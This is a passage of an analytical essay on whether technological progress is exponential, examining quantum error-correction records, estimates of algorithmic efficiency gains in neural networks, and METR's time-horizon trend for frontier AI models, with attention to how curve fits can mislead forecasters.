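The computation needed to simulate a quantum chip on a classical computer can grow exponentially even when engineering progress is slow. A laboratory that added one good qubit a month would double that computation every month, though its number of qubits would grow only linearly. The growth becomes doubly exponential only if the number of usable qubits also grows exponentially, and three months of comparisons cannot show that.

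Neven's metric also depends on how good the ordinary computers are. Andrew Childs, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Maryland, doubted that the rate was doubly exponential after accounting for improvements in classical chips and algorithms. D-Wave's lost speed-ups support his concern, because they show that a new algorithm on an ordinary computer can lower the measured power of an unchanged quantum chip.

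Based on his law, Neven expected Google to achieve quantum supremacy in 2019, and Google claimed to have done so that year. The claim was disputable. Sevilla and Riedel cite an estimate that Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, could have done the same task in 2.5 days. Even if the claim holds, reaching one milestone on time is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because an ordinary exponential could have reached it in the same year. Testing the law would require repeatedly comparing the best quantum chips with the best classical methods over several years.

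### A bit that lasted two hours

Better evidence of accelerating progress comes from experiments on error correction. *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) compares four experiments by one research group, first at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and later at Google. Each experiment stored a single ordinary bit, a 0 or a 1, on a quantum chip using a *repetition code*. This code spreads the bit over many physical qubits so that if a few flip, the others can be used to detect and correct the errors.

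The doubling times in this table follow from the half-lives that Gidney reports.

| Year | Physical qubits | Half-life of the bit | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 100 microseconds | – | – |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds | 30× | 17 months |
| 2023 | 51 | 300 milliseconds | 100× | 3.6 months |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours | 24,000× | 25 days |

This improvement is superexponential. A forecaster in 2021 who assumed a constant doubling time of 17 months would have predicted a half-life of about 13 milliseconds in 2024, too low by a factor of more than 500,000. Most errors in extrapolating young technologies come from expecting early gains to continue, but here the gains accelerated.

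Gidney explains the pattern with a model of two exponentials, one inside the other. The half-life of a bit in a repetition code is roughly

*L* = *C* × λ^*q*,

where *q* is the number of physical qubits, λ measures their quality and *C* is a constant. Each extra qubit multiplies the half-life by λ. If λ stays at 2 and the number of qubits doubles every year from a single qubit, then *q* = 2^*t* after *t* years and

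*L* = *C* × 2^(2^*t*).

If *C* is one microsecond, the half-life is two microseconds at the start, 16 after two years and 256 after three. It passes 65 milliseconds in the fourth year and an hour in the fifth. An observer would see several years of results too small to matter, then a sudden large increase. Neven's law has the same form, but Gidney's metric is a physical lifetime that researchers can measure without comparing it to another computer.

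The model is broadly right, but the four experiments do not fit its simplest version. The number of physical qubits rose from 9 to 59 in ten years, doubling every 3.7 years. At Rose's rate of doubling every year, it would have passed 9,000. The effect of each extra qubit also varied. Between 2014 and 2021, 12 more qubits accompanied a 30-fold gain, so λ would have been about 1.33 if nothing else had changed. At that value, the half-life should have been about 15 seconds in 2023 and a little over two minutes in 2024. The actual half-life was 50 times shorter than this in 2023 and 50 times longer in 2024. Most of the 2024 gain therefore had little to do with the eight qubits added that year.

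Gidney's explanation is that obstacles temporarily limit the half-life. In 2023 the obstacle was cosmic rays and other high-energy events, which occasionally disabled the whole chip at once. Adding qubits to a repetition code does not help when they all fail together. In 2024 a design change called gap engineering greatly reduced the problem, and the half-life jumped to the level that better qubits had already made possible. He thinks that without such obstacles the half-life would have been too long to measure by 2023.

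Another obstacle is *leakage*, in which a qubit absorbs too much energy and ends up in a state that is neither 0 nor 1. Leaked qubits accumulate and eventually ruin the computation unless designers find a way to reset them. Even if engineers solve every problem on the chip, they can't store a bit for longer than the time between power cuts unless they have a backup generator.

The obstacles make the series hard to extrapolate. If the next obstacle is difficult to remove, the half-life could stay flat for years, as total cost did in the trial-and-error model when one component was much harder to improve than the rest. A forecaster could easily mistake that flat stretch for the limit of the technology. Forecasters also shouldn't assume that the gain of 24,000 times in one year will be repeated, since the group could remove the limit set by cosmic rays only once.

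### From a protected bit to a protected qubit

An ordinary hard disk can keep a bit for years, so a quantum chip that keeps one for two hours is useful only as practice for protecting a qubit, which is the purpose of error correction. Protecting a qubit is harder because an ordinary bit can go wrong only by flipping between 0 and 1, while a qubit can also suffer a *phase flip*, an error in the relationship between its 0 and 1 parts. Something as slight as an accidental measurement can cause a phase flip, and the repetition code makes phase flips worse.

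Correcting both kinds of error requires a more complex method, such as the surface code. In 2024 the best surface-code experiment had an error in about 0.1% of rounds of correction, which gave the protected qubit a half-life of about 300 microseconds. If the protected bit improved steadily between the experiments of 2014 and 2021, it probably passed that level around 2016, about eight years before the protected qubit. The qubit's half-life was also more than 20 million times shorter than the bit's.

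Gidney expects it to follow a similar path. In a surface code, quadrupling the number of physical qubits, without changing their quality, should square the error rate, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million. The half-lives below are his. The years are calculated by assuming that the number of physical qubits doubles either every year, as in his simple model, or every 3.7 years, as in the group's repetition codes.

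| Physical qubits | Errors per round | Half-life | Year with yearly doubling | Year with 3.7-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2024 | 1 in a thousand | 300 microseconds | 2024 | 2024 |
| 4 times as many | 1 in a million | 300 milliseconds | 2026 | 2031 |
| 16 times as many | 1 in a trillion | 3 days | 2028 | 2039 |

One more quadrupling would give a calculated half-life of billions of years, but some other obstacle would set the limit first. Both columns of dates hold the quality of the physical qubits fixed. Better qubits would make the dates earlier, while new obstacles or trouble wiring a larger chip would make them later. Gidney expects the quality of qubits to stop being a barrier by about 2030, though he lists their number and speed as separate barriers. His argument that progress will accelerate is sound as long as the number of good qubits keeps growing exponentially.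 The date is much less certain because it depends on the growth rate, which has been well below yearly doubling in the group's own record.

The 2024 results count heavily against the ceiling that Kalai proposed in *The Argument against Quantum Computers*. Gidney reports that error-corrected qubits have begun to outperform the physical qubits they are made of, which should not happen if noise prevents working error correction. The results are less of a problem for Sevilla and Riedel, who gave proof-of-concept fault tolerance less than a 5% chance of arriving before 2026. Their index reaches 1 only when a machine can support a logical qubit with an error rate of 10^(−18), and the 2024 qubit's error rate was about 10^15 times higher, so fault tolerance arrived early only by a looser definition.

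The National Academies committee pointed out that growth in the number of physical qubits also depends on money. Chip makers could pay for each generation with sales of the previous one. Quantum computing had no such income in 2018, and the consultancy Gartner had listed it as more than ten years from commercial use in 11 of its annual reviews between 2000 and 2017. The committee thought that a useful application for small, error-prone machines could start a similar cycle of sales and investment. Without such an application, it thought funding would be less likely to grow fast enough to support a curve like Moore's law, and might even shrink. The 2026 roadmaps from IBM and Quantinuum, another quantum computing company, project machines with hundreds to thousands of logical qubits, so investors may have to pay for several more generations before the machines earn much.

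## Efficiency gains in neural network architectures

A neural network is a program with many numbers, called parameters, that training gradually adjusts until the program does well on examples. The architecture is the pattern of calculations that uses those parameters. Nobody has to manufacture an architecture, so Wright's law hardly applies. Once a researcher publishes a better one, others can copy it at almost no cost, without waiting for a new factory as they often must for a better chip.

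AI models improve partly because developers use more computation and data. To isolate the contribution of better methods, researchers estimate *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

### From a ratio to a doubling time

To measure efficiency gains, researchers choose a score that an older network achieved, train newer networks until they match it, and count the arithmetic operations each one needed. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this method to AlexNet, an image classifier whose success in 2012 started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet, a 2019 network, reached the same accuracy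 with one forty-fourth of the computation.

A 44-fold gain contains log₂ 44, or about 5.46, doublings. Over seven years (84 months), the doubling time is

84 / 5.46 ≈ 15.4 months,

which is close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown reported. Elsewhere they give the period as six years, which would shorten the doubling time to 13 months.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on training choices that have little to do with architecture. One is how long the older network trained. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time 17 months. Another is how quickly the corrections shrink during training. Hernandez and Brown changed this, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks two- to fourfold.

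Measuring gains against a fixed level of performance also leaves out the advances that first made that level possible. Nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, so the measured gain starts at 1 in 2012, no matter how large that year's advance was.

### Four early estimates

Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source versions of popular networks and drew an exponential trend through the most efficient ones. They gave no confidence interval and did not compare the exponential with other curves. When they repeated the analysis with a more accurate network, ResNet-50, as the target, efficiency doubled every 17 months, so the result did not seem to depend much on the target.

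In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published results for over a hundred image classifiers instead of retraining them. They fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on computation, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. When they estimated the halving time separately for each accuracy target, it was 7.7 months for 60% and 0.67 months for 88%. Early networks could barely reach 88% with any amount of computation, so almost any later network that reached it looks like an enormous advance.

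Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress, but they say their data were too sparse to test that assumption.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, for example by playing a video game. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) uses learning curves from published papers to measure how much experience each method needed to reach a given score. Efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari games, every 5 to 24 months on simulated movement tasks, and every 4 to 9 months on movement tasks where the program receives only images as input. These are ranges across tasks and scores, not confidence intervals.

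Dorner fitted exponentials without testing them against other curves, and progress was uneven. Atari methods hardly improved in 2016, then improved quickly after researchers invented a new approach in 2017. On one movement task, the fitted trend implied that within six and a half years a program would be able to learn to walk from a single moment of experience, which is almost certainly impossible. The metric also differs from the others in this section, because a method can reduce the experience it needs by doing more computation on each moment of it.

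The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using a formula of this kind:

*L* = *A* / (*N*e^(*at*))^α + *B* / (*D*e^(*bt*))^β.

Here *L* is the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, *N* is the model's number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text it trained on, and *t* is time. The other letters are constants. The two exponential factors make a newer model perform as if it were larger and had trained on more text. Since training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, the two rates add, and the doubling time is ln 2 / (*a* + *b*). Ho and colleagues estimated it at 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

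The formula assumes exponential progress, but Ho and colleagues also tried alternatives. Some allowed α and β to change over time, so that newer models would benefit more from extra computation, and these fitted the data about as well. The researchers also checked whether the rate of progress had changed after a particular year. A break at the start of 2017 looked large, while breaks in other years made little difference. They warned that they had too little data to detect modest changes. Their results are compatible with exponential progress as well as other kinds.

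All four studies chose tasks on which researchers had worked hard and made obvious progress, so the tasks are not a representative sample of algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers in which around half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the trend in language models and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. They acknowledged that no comparison in their data showed a gain half that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions could have produced the estimated gain.

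They began with *ablation* experiments on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. These experiments remove or reverse one improvement at a time to see how much worse the system becomes. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. Nearly all leading language models now use some version of this architecture.

No single change doubled the network's efficiency. Training took 1.44 times as much computation with the older way of encoding word positions as with the newer one. It took 1.87 times as much when the normalization step, which rescales values inside the network, was left in its original place, and 1.67 times as much with the older training procedure. Different schedules for reducing the learning rate differed by less than 5%.

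The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reversing four improvements made since 2017. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suspect that the parts of a modern design work well together, so replacing one with an older part lowers efficiency by more than the newer part originally raised it. Combining the gains that individual papers claim will therefore tend to overstate total progress.

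The researchers also compared the modern transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older architecture that processes text in order while updating an internal memory. At this small scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, such as better training text, the total efficiency gain was about 76 times, far less than 22,000.

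### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both architectures at many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each architecture, loss fell with computation according to

*L* − 1.9 = *AC*^(−α),

where *C* is the training computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. On a logarithmic plot the two transformers follow nearly parallel lines, so the modern one saves about the same proportion of computation at any size. The LSTM's line is shallower, so it falls further behind as budgets grow.

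Suppose an old architecture has exponent α₁ and a new one α₂. To match a new model that used computation *C*, the old architecture needs an amount proportional to *C*^(α₂/α₁). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts, and is therefore proportional to

*C*^(α₂/α₁ − 1).

With these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows as the budget raised to a power of about 0.39, so a tenfold larger budget multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 times at a high loss and 29 times at a lower one. Extending the lines to 2017 budgets gives a gain of about 77 times.

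The training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, fast enough to make one old invention look like continuous progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of modern transformers with the same design but a larger budget each year. The models also used *mixture of experts*, a technique that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays about twofold.

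The table below applies those rates to an invented starting gain of 100 over an LSTM and assumes that budgets stop growing after year three.

| Year | Training budget | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |
| 4 | 69 | 433 | 2 |
| 5 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

The perfectly exponential growth in the first four rows of the third column comes entirely from growth in spending, and it stops when spending stops growing. A forecaster who saw only those rows could easily attribute it to a steady supply of new ideas. The rate of this kind of gain is measured per unit of growth in computation, and forecasters can convert it into a yearly rate only by assuming how fast budgets will grow.

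Conventional models of AI progress multiply the quality of algorithms by the amount of training computation, so better algorithms can raise capability without limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which algorithmic quality helps only up to the level of computation. If computation stays at 100 units, capability can never exceed 100 × 100, or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but the example shows how much a forecast can depend on an assumption that past data barely test.

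At the training budgets typical of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over a 2012-style LSTM, or about 2.1 times a year. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 model, accounts for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. At a budget about a million times smaller, the total gain could be only 20 times, which is less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law implies over ten years.

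The evidence for the direction of this effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Other researchers have found a similar difference in slopes for models of speech. But the largest LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budgets, so the estimate extrapolates very far beyond the data. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the lines still pass through the measured results at the low end. Researchers also have far more practice at training large transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

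### Why the estimates differ

Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and co-authors combined results from many tests into a common scale of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, tracked how much computation later developers needed to match abilities that others had already reached.

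This table converts all the estimates into gains per year. It leaves out Dorner's, which concern experience and not computation.

| Estimate | Models covered | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
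| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent language models | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Gundlach and colleagues' range comes from varying the slopes by a quarter, and MIRI's is an 80% interval around an overall guess of 20×. The ranges for the two December 2025 estimates come from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that a recalculation with updated data widened the interval for the 2024 estimate to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

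The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only a model's initial training. The later two also include some gains from *post-training*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Those gains may have been unusually large between 2023 and 2025, so a higher figure for those years does not necessarily contradict a lower one for the previous decade.

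Better training data probably explains another large part of the efficiency gains. As Epoch AI points out, progress of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. The two architectures don't look different enough to explain that. Developers have become much better at filtering text, and they also train small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. Such figures usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model, so they understate how much is needed to reach the same ability from scratch.

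The high estimates also depend on small numbers of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Researchers can discard such an absurd result, but smaller errors of the same kind are harder to spot. Estimates also vary with the method used. The *Rosetta Stone* study estimated the rate in three ways and got gains of about 6, 10 and 20 times a year.

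*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computation needed for the same ability differed by up to 61-fold because of developers' own techniques, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers. Statistical studies usually assume that every developer is equally efficient at any given date. When developers differ this much, a change in which of them publish their figures can look like progress over time. Epoch AI cites a criticism that assuming equal efficiency could have made the 2024 estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

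According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of using a model with a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. These prices do not settle how fast efficiency is improving, because they also reflect cheaper chips, commercial pricing and longer training of small models. Adjusted for hardware, the fall is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024.

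Epoch AI's best guess is that the efficiency of recent language models improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. That estimate is reasonable if it includes gains from better data and post-training, but the evidence for architectures alone points to a much lower rate. None of the estimates shows that the rate is constant, although *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes algorithmic efficiency as having improved steadily and exponentially over the past decade.

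### Convolutional networks after 2012

A trend across architectures does not show how any one of them improved after its introduction. The best-documented single family is convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters and include AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown list each network that reached AlexNet's accuracy with less computation than any before it.

| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet |
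|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44× |

Counting in whole years, efficiency doubled every 11 months up to 2014, every 16 months from 2014 to 2017, and every 22 months from 2017 to 2019. The growth rate seems to start high and fall, as in the trial-and-error model with constant effort, but the fast start depends on how long AlexNet trained. If it took 62 passes through the data instead of 90, GoogLeNet's gain would be about threefold and the first doubling time about 15 months. The slower pace at the end is based on only three networks, so the record is too short to distinguish a slowdown from a constant rate with some bad luck.

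It also contains a long flat stretch, since no network set an efficiency record between 2014 and 2017. ResNet (2015) was much more accurate than AlexNet but too large to match AlexNet's accuracy efficiently. Hernandez and Brown made a ResNet 2.1 times as efficient at this task just by shrinking it. The flat stretch may therefore mean only that designers were aiming for higher accuracy.

Effort was growing quickly too. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought this growth was probably important for sustaining the pace of progress. Although much of that money went into things other than image classifiers, the growth in investment makes the record a poor guide to what a fixed number of researchers could have achieved.

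2012 is also a questionable starting point. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits by 1989. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt that network at its original size and added modern training techniques, which cut its error rate by about 60%. Convolutional networks were at least 23 years old when the efficiency record began, and the record covers their progress after they had attracted money and attention rather than in the years just after their invention.

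### Transformers after 2017

Transformers have a better-documented start, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments compare only an early version with a modern one, so they show how much transformers improved but not whether the improvement was steady. The doubling times below assume that the improvement took six years, from 2017 to 2023. Each row adds to the one above.

| Improvements counted | Total gain | Average doubling time |
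|---|---|---|
| Four changes to the design and training schedule | 1.3× | 15 years |
| Mixture of experts | 2.7× | 4 years |
| Chinchilla scaling, at 2023 budgets | 10× | 22 months |
| Better training text and word splitting | about 50× | 13 months |

Only the first two rows are mainly about architecture, and they show slow progress. Rebalancing model size and training text largely corrected a mistake, so developers could do it only once. The last row uses figures from other studies that Gundlach and colleagues considered highly uncertain. Even with everything included, the doubling time is longer than the 8.4 months Ho and colleagues found for language models in general.

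Most of the measured progress therefore came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and from growing compute budgets, which increased the benefit of that change. Later refinements to the architecture added comparatively little that these experiments could detect. Some made training more stable or faster on real hardware without reducing the number of operations, so those gains do not appear in the table.

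The 2024 estimates by Ho and colleagues seem to conflict with this. They credited the transformer with a gain of only about 7.2 times (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), or some 20% of all algorithmic progress. They also found no slowdown after its release, which they took as evidence against the idea that later advances had been less important. But their formula treats the transformer as reducing loss by the same percentage at every scale. If its advantage grows faster with computation than this implies, the formula will attribute the extra growth to the passage of time, because newer models are also larger. In that case, the two sets of results are compatible, and part of the steady progress after 2017 comes from the transformer's increasing advantage as models grew.

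Researchers also proposed many variants of the LSTM, but most brought little benefit, according to a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

### Architectures that have not yet been scaled up

An invention whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive when it is new. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers in small experiments. A laboratory that tested a transformer only at that size might have seen no progress and dropped it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. An architecture's early results may therefore reflect its developers' budgets more than its potential.

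State-space models have attracted interest as an alternative to transformers since about 2021. Like LSTMs, they read text in order and keep a running summary of it, but developers can train them much more efficiently on modern chips. The 2024 dataset includes some state-space models but groups them with LSTMs and other non-transformer designs. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to the whole group and got a doubling time of 8.8 months, with an interval so wide that it included no progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues did not test state-space models. Neither study can show whether these models have improved exponentially since their introduction. Testing this would require training versions from successive years to the same loss, at several sizes, and comparing the computation each one used.

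## Curves fitted to the abilities of frontier AI models

Efficiency estimates hold performance fixed, so they do not measure how fast the best AI models gain new abilities, and scores on a single test cannot rise above 100%. In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure with no maximum, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Much of the recent argument about whether AI improves exponentially is about METR's plot of these horizons.

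### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean time of their successful attempts became the task's length. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at every task. For each model, the researchers fitted the formula

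P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. With natural logarithms and β at 0.86, a model with a horizon of one hour should complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Real models are similar, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

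The S-curve in this formula describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, not growth over time. A second step estimates growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons plotted against release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

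Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the first step does not use release dates. The exponential pattern is therefore a finding, whereas the formula Ho and colleagues used for language-model efficiency had one built in. The exponential also fitted much better than the two other trends tested in the 2025 paper, a linear one and a hyperbolic one that would reach infinity at a finite date.

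The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI models, every horizon is too long by a similar factor, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

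A model's time horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure the tasks. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and Kwa and colleagues found that AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a capable newcomer, which an experienced colleague might finish in half an hour or less.

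### Faster doubling since 2023

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks, known as Time Horizon 1.1. This table compares doubling times in days on the original and larger sets. The last column converts the new figures into growth per year.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6× |
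| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17× |

The first revised figure combines new estimates with the old ones for three models from before 2023.

The fitted trend is steeper when the fit starts later. Either growth has been superexponential, or it switched to a faster exponential around 2024, much as Nordhaus found for computers in the 1940s. But the measured growth depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Between the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original tasks and 91-fold on the revised ones. METR thinks the revised tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

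Another part of the apparent acceleration may come from using human time as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller improvement in ability than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

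GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the revised tasks. OpenAI's o1, released that December, reached 40 minutes, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That eightfold gain, which crosses most of the flat range, implies a doubling time of about 69 days. The next eightfold gain, from o1 to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, took almost a year, or about 118 days per doubling. These are only three noisy points, but they suggest that the 89-day figure is partly due to easier gains in the flat range.

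### Models that outgrew the tasks

A horizon is easy to estimate when a model succeeds at many tasks and fails at many longer ones. Once it succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

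In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates the trend, follows METR's rule of excluding models measured above 16 hours from the fit. This avoids unreliable measurements but also removes the strongest recent models, so the fitted line could be too shallow.

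METR extended the measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This doubling time falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. These numbers are second-hand, but they give no sign of a slowdown.

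The new trend applies to tasks whose answers a program can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A lower level of ability does not imply slower growth. In a January note, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, a lag of five to seven doublings, but similar exponential trends across domains. In the 2025 paper, models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with scarce resources or changing conditions, but improved on them at a similar pace.

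In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam presents evidence against the slope of METR's trend. He reports that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the trend predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and the mix of work that employees gave to AI may have changed in that time. But if the difference lasts, METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how fast AI improves at ordinary work.

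### A logistic curve with its inflection in the past

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a different curve to METR's horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that had advanced the frontier, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

*h* = γσ(δ₁*d* + δ₂),

where *d* is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling and the other two constants set the curve's steepness and position. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. On this account, absolute gains had already begun to shrink.

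METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects logistic fits because growth has not slowed. It also notes that, without a slowdown, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings, a common problem when estimating a ceiling from the early part of a curve. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust any estimated ceiling, including one so high that it hardly matters, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away. Ge and colleagues argued on similar grounds only that a plateau was plausible, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

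They also proposed an explanation for how an approaching plateau could have looked like steady exponential growth. In their account, two technologies contributed to the horizons. The first is the base language model, which developers improved by adding data and parameters. The second is reasoning, in which developers train a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The formula is

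*h* = γ₁*b*(1 + γ₂*r*),

where *b* is the quality of the base model, *r* is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. When both *b* and *r* follow logistic curves, the base model's inflection comes on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

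### What happens when S-curves multiply

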